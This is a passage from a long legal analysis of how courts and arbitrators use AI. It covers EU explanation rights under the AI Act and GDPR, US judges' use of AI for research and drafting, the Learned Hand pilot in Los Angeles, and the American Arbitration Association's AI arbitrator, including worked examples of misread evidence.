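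The tenant would see the mistake at once. But the court might write that an assistant summarised the exhibits and that she had not met her obligations under the lease, which would add almost nothing to the judgment. Recital 171 supports the fuller answer because it calls for an explanation that people can use to exercise their rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

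Even a good explanation might come too late, because Article 86 sets no deadline for the court to answer, does not extend the time for an appeal, and does not reopen the judgment.

The court might also be able to withhold the explanation, because Article 86 allows exceptions and restrictions under EU law, or under national law that complies with EU law. Rules on the secrecy of deliberation are an obvious possibility, and could cover both the summary and the judge's use of it. Metikoš warns that national legislators could in theory restrict the right however they see fit. This slightly overstates their freedom, since a restriction that made a trial unfair would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But the tenant would have to win that argument before she could return to her own case.

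### Data protection and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, it generally gives people the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

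In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this information must include in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the assessment.

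The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so the customer can see which of her personal data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but just giving her a complex formula is not.

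The ruling also limits secrecy. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must submit the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that EU law was incompatible with an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. By analogy, a national law that exempted every use of AI in court from Article 86 might be open to challenge too, though protecting judges' deliberations is a more important aim than protecting a credit agency's business.

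This standard would suit the tenant well because the court would have to tell her that it took the date of her notice to be April 2 and compared that date with the 30-day limit. Since the court would have to identify the data and explain how it used them, it would also find it harder to offer her only a harmless counterfactual, which was Huang and Grote's worry.

But the standard probably does not apply to the tenant, because a judge decided her case. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself because lenders drew strongly on it. The tenant could argue that her judge drew just as strongly on the summary. Metikoš doubts that *SCHUFA* will often help litigants, since judges are free to disagree with a system. A misdated email is also much less like a decision than a credit score. And the argument would have the odd result that she was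 entitled to an explanation only if the judge had not exercised proper control. Metikoš rightly objects that a judge's scrutiny is no substitute for a litigant's, since the litigant may know things that the judge does not.

National authorities disagree about whether Article 15(1)(h) applies only to automated decisions under Article 22. The regulation requires information about such decisions "at least in those cases", which does not rule out others. Metikoš reports that the District Court of Amsterdam reads the right narrowly, while Austria's data-protection authority applies it to automated processing more generally.

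The tenant could also use the right to a copy of her personal data, which applies whether or not a decision was automated. The date she complained is information about her, and the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected. But the regulation also lets member states restrict these rights to protect judicial independence and court proceedings, and data-protection authorities do not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

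Criminal defendants have even less of a right to an explanation. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, governs much of the personal data that criminal courts handle. Metikoš finds no right in the directive to information about a system's logic, and its binding rules on automated decisions guarantee only human intervention. A defendant in Payalef's position would have to rely mainly on Article 86, if the system was high-risk, and on the right to a fair trial.

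### Metikoš's case for designing systems that people can challenge

Metikoš argues that a right to an explanation is not enough if a court has already bought a system that nobody can explain. He writes about profiling systems such as COMPAS, which American courts have used to predict reoffending. A defendant might dispute the factors that such a system uses, the data it holds about him, the correlations it relies on or the weight it gives them. Metikoš identifies three obstacles to giving the defendant that information.

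An AI system may be technically opaque because it applies too many rules for a person to follow, relies on patterns that make no sense to humans, or keeps changing as it learns. Metikoš gives the example of a system that rates an inmate as likely to reoffend because his name has five letters. Researchers can build a simpler model that imitates an opaque one, but the imitation may be inaccurate. When journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, from the outside and reported racial bias, other researchers disputed their findings. Metikoš therefore wants courts to choose models that people can read directly whenever explanations after the fact are inadequate. He cites studies in which simple models predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

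People who know what a system looks for may game it by changing their answers. In 2020 a Dutch court accepted this argument when it refused to order an explanation of a psychological test for gun permits, and it found no breach of the right to a fair trial. Uber made a similar argument to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about its fraud-detection system.

Third parties' rights can also block an explanation. The company behind COMPAS treated its workings as proprietary, which made it difficult for outsiders to assess the system. Metikoš suggests that before courts buy a system, they sign contracts requiring the developer to allow explanations. He also recommends that developers and courts record their design choices and the data they enter.

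Article 13 of the AI Act requires a system that the deployer can interpret, but no provision of the Act requires one that a litigant can understand. Metikoš warns that courts should not use explanations to make litigants find the faults in a bad system.

All three obstacles are much smaller for a tool that summarises evidence. No readable substitute for a large language model performs as well, but the tenant only needs to see that the assistant chose April 2 and which page it relied on, not why it chose that date. Her emails already exist, so she cannot adapt them to the software. A reference to page one of her own exhibit reveals nothing about how the developer built the product. She can get that reference only if someone built the assistant to provide it, which supports Metikoš's main point about design.

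### Whether fair-trial rights already fill the gap

A sceptic could argue that courts don't need the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, because Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights already protects the parties. Article 6 applies now to every AI tool, whatever its category under the Act. Metikoš notes that the adversarial process it guarantees can extend to observations from the court itself. Judges must also give reasons that allow a party to appeal effectively, and the tenant's vague judgment arguably fails that test. An appeal court can set aside a judgment for inadequate reasons, whereas Article 86 leaves the judgment as it is.

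Metikoš replies that Article 6 entitles litigants only to what the court has. In *Yvon v. France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that a party need not disclose documents it has not presented to the court. If a judge receives a risk score with no explanation, the defendant gets only the score. The duty to give reasons helps only after the verdict. Article 6 also governs proceedings before a court, not how a company designed its software beforehand.

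These gaps are serious for a risk score but matter less for a summary, because the judge has the text the tenant needs. Her difficulty is that the summary may count as the judge's private preparation, like a clerk's bench memo, rather than as an observation put before the court. *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), which Metikoš cites on the limits of Article 6, offers her some support. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because a dead patient's parents could not comment effectively on a medical expert's report, even though they could criticise it once it was finished. The comparison is imperfect because the report was evidence, while the assistant's summary is not supposed to add any.

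Winning that argument would give her a right to see the summary, but that right would be of little use if the software had deleted it. Article 6 does not specify which software a court must buy, but a court can require in its purchase contract that the assistant save every summary with the case file.

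## AI research and drafting in American judges' chambers

American judges use AI mainly to research the law and search case files, and a few now draft rulings with it. Whether the parties may see what the AI produced depends largely on whether courts treat it like a law clerk or an outside legal expert. A clerk's memos stay private, but ethics rules require a judge who consults an outside legal expert to tell the parties and let them respond. Courts have not settled which comparison is right, and most keep no public record of how their judges use AI.

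### How many federal judges use AI

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed federal judges in December 2025. They listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges, drew a random sample of 502 that kept the proportions of each type, and emailed those selected a five-minute questionnaire. Of the 502, 112 (22.3%) replied. Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) describes the study as the first of its kind to use a random sample, as far as the researchers know.

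More than 60% of the judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly, and 38.4% had never used any. The most common were the AI research tools in Westlaw, a legal database (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%). The judges also said which tasks they used AI for:

| Task | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
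| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Each of the last two rows represents two judges out of 110. Clerks and other staff seem to use AI somewhat more, with 39.8% of judges reporting that their staff use it for legal research. Several judges admitted they did not know what their staff did.

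The survey's margin of error is about nine percentage points, but only if the judges who replied are like those who did not. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to reply, and those who use it quietly may have been less likely. Only six appeal judges replied, so the survey provides almost no evidence about appeal courts. It is also a year old, and AI use has probably grown since.

Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work, although they had just reported using particular AI tools, three of the judges weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that the judges overlooked this use or use AI too rarely to count it. A duty to disclose AI use would miss judges who do not notice that they are using it, which can easily happen when the AI is part of a database they have searched for years.

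A third of the judges surveyed allow their staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibit it and 24.1% have no official policy. The questionnaire did not ask whether judges tell the parties about AI use. In written comments, some judges explained their bans. One judge's clerk, out of curiosity, had asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

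### Judge Rodriguez's experiment

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and one of the survey's authors, tested whether AI could draft findings, one of the slowest parts of his job. He used *La Union Del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a challenge to a Texas election law called S.B. 1, on part of which he ruled in 2024. The case involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) explains that his chambers uploaded the testimony, the exhibits, both sides' briefs and his earlier orders to a secure site run by Merlin, a company that makes search software for lawyers. For the test, he chose a provision restricting paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots. He published his own ruling on the provision before asking Merlin's AI tool to draft findings, and he left that ruling out of the upload so that it could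 not influence the result.

Rodriguez first asked for a complete opinion on whether the restriction violated the right to free speech. The tool, which used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, summarised every document and then wrote a 12-page draft from the summaries. Only two or three pages were relevant. The draft discussed parts of S.B. 1 that he had not asked about and parties who had left the case. It was also vague about which groups had standing (enough of a stake in the dispute to sue). It applied the same legal test as Rodriguez, but he suspected that the tool had picked the plaintiffs' preferred test only because they had filed more briefs than the state. Nobody could have told this from the draft, because the test was also the one he thought correct.

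For his second attempt, Rodriguez asked only for findings of fact, named the parties and listed the points to cover. The tool wrote ten pages that impressed him, with specific and accurate examples. These included a group that had cancelled its candidate forums and a state official who could not say how close a canvasser had to be for a conversation to count as "in-person".

Much of this improvement came from Judge Rodriguez's instructions. He asked for facts "showing how Section 7.04 has limited" the groups' free speech, and for examples of witnesses who found the restriction confusing. He did not ask for evidence that any group had carried on as before or that any witness had understood the law. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to build some of his own judgments into the prompt, which was harmless because he had already decided the case. If a judge used the same prompt before deciding,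 the draft could be one-sided even if every sentence were accurate. Texas could check every citation without discovering why, but would see the reason immediately if it could read the prompt.

Zeller (2026), in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that Rodriguez and his clerks took ten months to produce a 140-page opinion, including weeks on the findings of fact, whereas the AI produced a first draft within minutes. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the draft still needed checking and the judge who wrote the successful prompt had spent ten months learning which facts mattered. But the model used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is much weaker than current models, which would probably make fewer of the mistakes in the first draft.

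Rodriguez also compared two summaries of testimony about curbside voting, in which disabled voters vote from their cars. An intern wrote one and the AI tool produced the other. The tool answered in seconds and linked each point to the transcript, but he found the intern's version more focused. The intern had noted that the process could take more than 45 minutes and that a voter's private helper had to sign an oath under S.B. 1. The AI summary mentioned neither, but said that curbside voting was available at every polling place and that election workers in Houston's county had training in it. The intern was summarising one witness and the tool drew on several, so the difference is not evidence of bias. But a disabled voter challenging S.B. 1 would surely want the judge to read about the 45 minutes, and a judge can't find what a summary leaves out by following its links to the record.

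In that article Rodriguez wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft the orders he filed. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that Rodriguez now sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the outcome, in areas of law he knows well.

### Learned Hand and the legal publishers' tools

In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing an AI assistant made for judges by a company called Learned Hand. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that six civil judges and their research attorneys have access under a contract worth roughly $314,000. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement that lets seven of its attorneys use the tool, mainly to draft research memos.

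Judges upload the case papers and receive material suited to the type of motion before them. The assistant, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, organises the record, researches the law, analyses the motion, drafts text and checks citations. Learned Hand says that all the assistant's output links to the source in the case file and that the software runs several rounds of verification. The company also says it tests for accuracy and bias, but as of May 2026 it had not published the results. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report quoted in Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the assistant can use samples of a judge's writing. An AI draft in the judge's style would be harder for the parties to recognise than the stray line in the Esquel judgment.

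The parties have no right to see any of this material. Both courts require disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document, so a judge who rewrites one paragraph of an AI draft apparently does not have to disclose the use of AI. Neither court would tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know that the court is testing the tool on their cases.

Los Angeles officials have given conflicting accounts of the pilot. The court's executive officer said that judges mainly use the assistant to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. A spokesperson said that the court tests it only on motions already decided, although the contract allows testing on live cases. Samantha Jessner, a judge in the pilot, told Wu that she uses AI to help draft rulings. But Lawrence Riff, the court's supervising civil judge, denies in the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing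 AI. What does that mean?* (2026) that judges are using generative AI to draft orders. These statements may be compatible, since a tentative ruling is not yet an order and the pilot may have changed over time. Even so, a litigant with a motion pending that spring could not tell which account applied to her.

The Los Angeles contract also allows the court to use the assistant where the stakes are much higher, for motions to exclude evidence from criminal trials and requests to reopen convictions. Two judges told CalMatters about a presentation at which colleagues said it might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets prisoners challenge a conviction or sentence on the ground of racial bias. The court and the company say they have no such plans. If the assistant were used for these petitions, it might draft a tentative denial at the first stage, before the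 court has appointed a lawyer for the prisoner. Only the prisoner could then object to an error, and would be poorly placed to spot one without a lawyer.

The large legal publishers sell similar tools. About a dozen of the 51 California courts that answered CalMatters said they use AI from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. These tools generally link to the cases and laws they cite. Wu mentions a 2024 Stanford study in which the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools made mistakes in 17 to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

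Judicial Analysis, a tool in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, may help the parties. It goes through both sides' briefs, finds relevant authorities that neither side cited, and flags problems with quotations (Ehrlich, 2026, *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*). Westlaw markets it to lawyers as "the same analysis of briefs from both parties that judges can see", so a lawyer can run it before the hearing and prepare an answer. This is a decent substitute for seeing the judge's copy, but she cannot be sure that the judge used the tool or got the same result. A self-represented litigant is unlikely to have a subscription.

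### Is the assistant more like a clerk or an outside expert?

Massachusetts and other states adapt the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct for their own judges. Rule 2.9 of the model code, like the Massachusetts version, lets a judge consult clerks and other court staff in private. A judge may also get written advice on the law from a disinterested outside expert, but must first tell the parties who the expert is and what the advice will cover. The parties can then object, and can respond to the advice itself. The code of conduct for federal judges has a similar provision.

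Judges who use AI usually compare it to a clerk. The Los Angeles court says it evaluates the AI tool Learned Hand by the standards it applies to clerks and research attorneys. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told ABA Journal that judges should treat AI like a first-year law clerk and double-check everything.

The comparison between AI and law clerks is strongest on authorship. Ehrlich, a lawyer who argues appeals in California, points out that American judges have relied on clerks for about 140 years and that few now write every word of their opinions. At an appeal court in Riverside, he has heard judges discuss a draft opinion as though none of them had helped to write it. An outside expert, in contrast, gives advice under her own name, and the judge does not normally sign it.

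But a clerk who cannot find good reasons for the result the judge wants will often say so, whereas a language model will usually produce reasons for whichever result it is asked to justify. Rodriguez's practice of deciding first and drafting afterwards means that he still makes the decision, but it removes some of the difficulty that might have made him reconsider.

A court can identify and discipline a clerk, as Giammalva Bonfigli pointed out in discussing the Esquel case. It can also dismiss her, and one judge in the survey called citing invented cases a "terminable offense". If it uses an AI assistant instead, the court can only cancel its contract with the software company. A litigant cannot sue the judge either. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court upheld the immunity of a judge facing that allegation.

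The rule on experts deals with this by letting the parties learn the expert's name, examine her, and object if she has a stake in the case. Similar rights would be valuable when a judge uses AI. Learned Hand uses Google's models, among others, and Google could easily be a defendant in Los Angeles. A clerk whose husband worked for Google would normally have to stay out of that case. There is no evidence that any model favours its maker in court, but the plaintiff might reasonably want a chance to object, and she cannot do so without knowing which models the judge is using.

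Whether an AI assistant brings in outside influence depends on what the judge asks it. Judges may research the law without telling anyone, and a search that returns a list of cases is much like library research. A treatise is also an outside influence, but its text is the same for every reader. An expert comments on the particular case, and an AI assistant can do the same. Christopher Patterson, a Florida judge, told Wu that he had asked an AI tool to "analyze the law based on these pleadings" and was told whether it was good law. If he had asked a law professor that question, the Model Code would have required him to notify the parties.

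The rules produce odd results if AI counts as neither a clerk nor an expert. One judge in the survey uses no AI tools but has a spouse who uses them and passes on the research. If the research concerns a pending case, the judge is receiving outside legal advice and arguably has to tell the parties, whereas a judge who typed the same question into the same tool arguably would not.

Courts could reduce outside influence by running the tools themselves. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) argues for a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the most advanced models. That would make an AI assistant somewhat more like a member of staff, although outside companies would still have trained the models.

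The comparisons with clerks and experts both fail here because an AI tool can repeat the same error across many courts. A clerk's misunderstanding affects one judge's cases, and an expert's usually affects one case. Learned Hand says that the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states also use its technology, and Los Angeles alone receives about 1.2 million new cases a year.

Shared errors also make an appeal court less likely to catch a trial court's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that neither side cites the decisive precedent and that a clerk has a one in ten chance of missing it. If the two courts rely on different clerks who make mistakes independently, the chance that both miss it is one in a hundred. If both courts rely on the same AI tool, which also misses the precedent one time in ten, the chance may be as high as one in ten.

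One advantage of shared software over hundreds of clerks is that the company can correct an error for every court at once, but someone has to notice the error first. A tenant who loses because of a misread lease sees only her own case, and her judge may assume the error was a one-off.

An AI assistant that finds documents or tidies a draft is comparable to a law clerk, but one that evaluates the parties' arguments is more like an expert. Clerks also evaluate arguments, in bench memos that the parties never see, but courts accept this privacy partly because they can choose, supervise and question the clerk. Courts have much less control over a commercial model.

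Applying the expert rule strictly would be cumbersome, since a judge might have to write to the parties before every question. Ehrlich suggests a simpler approach, in which a court openly presents an AI-drafted tentative opinion and asks the lawyers, "what has the analysis gotten wrong?" The Riverside appeal court already sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal, a month or two before they argue the case. In Los Angeles, Ehrlich's approach would often require only one more sentence in a tentative ruling, saying that AI helped to prepare it. The parties would not see what the AI had left out, and the judge might already be attached to the draft. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that courts could get "stuck to that initial analysis". But the parties would be able to respond while the judge could still change the decision.

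### The footnote about Judge Rodriguez

Rodriguez's openness about AI later gave an appeal court a reason to suspect him. *La Union Del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (2026), which the Fifth Circuit decided on February 12, concerned the canvassing restriction he had used in his experiment. eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026) reports that Judge Edith Jones criticised "shoddy hypothetical analysis" and attached a footnote about AI to that criticism.

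The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces the footnote from Judge Jones's Fifth Circuit opinion. Jones wrote that District Judge Rodriguez had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI "as an adjunct to his work" on some aspects of a Texas election case. She added, "Whether it was this case is uncertain", and warned that the public must not think federal judges outsource their judgment to AI. The other two panel judges joined her opinion.

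Zeller objects that the newspaper article does not support the insinuation. In the passage Zeller quotes, Rodriguez ran the evidence through an AI tool "out of curiosity" after he issued his opinion. Rodriguez's own article, published in 2025, names the case and gives the same order of events. Jones could have used it to identify the case he meant and to see that the AI draft came too late to influence the ruling she was reviewing.

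This defence needs qualifying, because Jones's phrase "adjunct to his work" fairly describes what Rodriguez did in the litigation as a whole. His chambers used Merlin's search software to find exhibits and testimony while drafting findings in the case, and he used an AI summary as a starting point for locating evidence. But the phrase is misleading in an opinion about the ruling on canvassing. Rodriguez says he tried the generative features only after publishing that ruling, so any such summary could have helped only with later ones.

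The case file apparently contained nothing that could show whether Rodriguez had used AI to decide the case. If he had, Texas would have had a serious complaint but no evidence for it. He says he did not, yet the appeals court's opinion questioned his work on the basis of a newspaper interview, and the groups that had won before him could respond only by asking for a rehearing. A dated log of his chambers' use of Merlin, kept under seal, would have let the appeals court check his account without reading any drafts.

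The Fifth Circuit already distrusted Rodriguez when it raised the suspicion. In August 2026, in another appeal from the same litigation, it complained that it had been "staying, vacating, and reversing" injunctions against S.B. 1 for years. The footnote may have made little difference to the February result, but other judges can learn from it to keep quiet about using AI. Rodriguez drew the footnote by describing his experiment in public, and a judge who had used AI to decide a case without telling anyone would have avoided it.

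In 2024, a log would have been enough, because it only had to show that Rodriguez used AI after he ruled. Now that he sometimes decides a case and then has AI draft the ruling, a log would also have to show that he decided before using the AI. The best evidence might be the prompt, if it began by telling the AI who had won and why.

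## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, launched a service in which an AI system drafts the decision, called an award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. In arbitration, the two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. Both sides know about the AI before they start, and they can correct its summaries of the case before the arbitrator decides. But they never see its legal analysis or its draft, and American courts rarely set aside an award just because it is wrong. Parties therefore have a good chance of correcting a misread document, but almost none of correcting a legal mistake.

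### How the parties agree to use it

At first the service took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without witnesses. The American Arbitration Association's web page *AI Arbitrator* now also lists commercial disputes. According to the association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, the service handles only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, an article for The Verge, that the association built the system on OpenAI's models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

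Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online and pays $2,500, which includes the human arbitrator's fee. The other side has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back. The case then moves to the association's ordinary process if the parties' contract provides for that.

Both sides agree that the AI will make a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The same clause in the first version, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), mentioned reviewing and validating but not revising. Another rule already allowed the arbitrator to rewrite the draft, so the new wording changes little in practice, but it makes clearer that the arbitrator's role goes beyond approving the draft.

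### What each side can see and correct

The claimant has ten business days to submit its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The respondent then has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten to reply. A respondent with a counterclaim gets one more reply. The AI and the arbitrator may consider only what is in these submissions.

| Stage | What the AI produces | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|
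| Submissions | Summaries of a party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The party, who confirms or edits them |
| Feedback | A summary of the whole case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline | Both parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
| Analysis | Summaries and then analyses of the key issues | The arbitrator only |
| Award | A draft award with brief reasons | The arbitrator only |

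The AI also picks the arbitrator from the association's roster, though a party can object to her, for example because of bias. She gets the summaries with the parties' comments and works through a series of screens where she can edit each key issue and comment on the AI's analysis of it. The AI then drafts the award, and she can approve, edit or rewrite any part. She has to issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback.

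The July release notes list several faults in this process. The association had fixed one that let arbitrators move on to the amount of the award before giving the required feedback on the key issues, and another that let the award step use an incomplete analysis. It had not yet fixed a fault that could make the case page wrongly show the claimant's position statement as missing. It asked users who notice this to get in touch so that it can confirm the arbitrator has everything. The notes do not mention whether any of these faults affected a real case. The association deserves credit for publishing them, and a claimant who knows about the position statement fault can check for it, but only the arbitrator would notice a fault in the analysis.

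### The missing figures

The association does not seem to have published how many cases the service has handled, how often parties correct a summary, how often arbitrators change a draft, or who wins. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had produced no awards as of March 2026, four months after its launch.

The American Arbitration Association advertises savings of 20 to 25% in time and 35 to 45% in cost. Before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures and attributed them to "early testing". On its current page, the association calls them "early results" but doesn't give the number of cases or the method, so they are weak evidence of what parties have saved.

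They also do not match the association's other projection. Akin's *International Arbitration* reports that the association expects cases that usually take 60 to 75 days to take 30 to 45, which would be a cut of 40 to 50%. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, a case without a counterclaim takes at least 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the feedback stage. The association must therefore be assuming that parties finish early, or counting from a later date.

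The most useful missing figure is how often arbitrators change the outcome the AI proposes. Feiner reports that the association thinks arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with each other as with the AI, but gives no numbers. If arbitrators very rarely change the outcome, the drafts may be good, or the arbitrators may barely check them. To find out which, the association could have a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft.

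### Why a challenge has to come before the award

After the award, a party has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors. She may not reconsider anything else.

A court will rarely help either. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 allows a court to set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded her powers, committed misconduct or showed bias, as the law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, and Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to set an award aside.

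Some courts also set aside awards that show "manifest disregard" of the law, which roughly means the arbitrator knew the law and chose to ignore it. In January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to settle whether this ground is valid (Bracewell, 2026). The ground is very narrow. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* describes a 2025 wage dispute in which a federal appeals court upheld an award despite an obvious mistake of fact.

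Such limited review makes sense because people choose arbitration partly to get a quick and final answer, and a full appeal on the facts and the law would turn arbitration into an extra stage before a lawsuit. But limited review also means that even an obvious error in an award usually stands.

### A misread invoice

Suppose a painting company sues a building contractor for two unpaid invoices. Invoice 117 is for the second floor of an office block and invoice 118 is for the third. Each is for $12,400, and they look identical apart from the number and one line of description. The AI's summary of the case includes this:

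> Exhibit 4: invoice for painting, $12,400. Exhibit 5: duplicate of Exhibit 4. Amount outstanding: $12,400.

At the feedback stage, the painter sees that half of what she is owed is missing. She writes, "Exhibit 5 is not a duplicate. It is invoice 118, for the third floor. The total owed is $24,800." The arbitrator opens the two exhibits, sees the different numbers and corrects the key issue before the AI drafts the award. The painter doesn't need a lawyer or any knowledge of how the system works to challenge the error.

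If she had missed the line, the award would probably have given her $12,400. She could have called this a calculation error, but the contractor would have answered that the arithmetic was right and that the arbitrator had decided there was only one invoice. A court would most likely have treated the error as a mistake of fact and let the award stand.

This is close to the timeline that would have saved the tenant's case, and it shows that a large institution can build such a step into its procedure. The step still works only if the arbitrator reads the painter's comment and looks at the exhibits.

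### A mistake about the law

Suppose the painter also claims $6,200 for repainting a corridor that the plumbers damaged. The contract requires a signed order for extra work, but the contractor's site manager approved this job by text message. The painter argues that the contractor gave up the right to insist on a signature because it had already paid for two other jobs approved by text. The contract also says that any such waiver must be in writing, but she cites a decision from her state's highest court that repeated payments can override even that kind of clause.

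The AI summarises all of this correctly, and she confirms it. Two weeks later she receives the award:

> The contract provides that a waiver must be in writing. The contractor signed no waiver. The claim for $6,200 is denied.

The reasoning ignores the decision she cited. She notices at once, but the arbitrator can no longer reconsider the claim, and a court would not normally correct an ordinary mistake of law. The feedback stage could not have helped her because the summary was accurate. The mistake arose in the analysis, where only the arbitrator could have caught it.

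The association could show the parties the AI's analysis before the arbitrator has formed a view, which would reveal nothing about her deliberation. Each side might get three days and one page to point out a misread exhibit or an overlooked authority. A defender of the service would point out that parties in ordinary arbitration do not see the arbitrator's draft either, but that draft records the arbitrator's own thinking.

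Doing this has drawbacks beyond a few days' delay. If the AI's analysis favoured the painter and the arbitrator then ruled against her, she would feel that she had won and then had the result taken away. Arbitrators might also become reluctant to depart from the analysis. The appeal judges in Riverside, California, take a similar risk every time they send the parties a tentative opinion. I think the risk is worth taking here too, because the parties have no real appeal afterwards.

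### Does confirming a summary waive a later objection?

The association's rules contain no provision that a party who confirms a summary gives up the right to object later. In most cases, losing that right would make little difference, because a factual error is not a ground for setting an award aside.

Confirmation could still hurt a party. If the painter had approved the line about the duplicate invoice and later asked for a correction, the contractor would have replied that she had agreed to it. She could have a similar problem if she approved a summary that left out one of her exhibits. An arbitrator's refusal to hear important evidence is misconduct under the Federal Arbitration Act, but a court would be unsympathetic to a party who had seen the omission and stayed silent. American courts often refuse to hear objections that a party could have raised during the arbitration.

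The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) calls the parties the "first level of human oversight". Asking them to review the system's summary makes sense because they know the documents best. But it also makes them partly responsible for catching the system's mistakes, and a painter working alone will do this less well than a contractor with a legal department. The rules do not specify the length of the feedback stage or the effect of not responding. They should provide that neither confirming a summary nor failing to respond to it is an admission, and that the arbitrator must still check the exhibits that decide the case.

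### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

John LaPaglia's case began with an ordinary arbitration that the same association ran before it launched the AI service. He claimed that Valve, which owns the online game store Steam, had used a monopoly to overcharge him by about $3,267. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers and rejected all of them in January 2025.

LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He argued that Saydah had combined the claims without LaPaglia's consent, had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and had handed his job to AI. To support the last claim, LaPaglia said that Saydah had told the parties that he used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club, and that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galapagos. Saydah issued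 the 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, following a ten-day hearing with a 2,000-page transcript. LaPaglia also said that some facts stated in the award were not in evidence, including that the children's game platform Roblox had succeeded with horror elements.

LaPaglia's lawyers also asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox passage, and got the answer that its features suggested AI. This is very poor evidence, because chatbots cannot reliably detect AI-written text. The other evidence is suggestive at most. Using ChatGPT for a club article does not show that Saydah used it for an award, and people also write quickly and get facts wrong.

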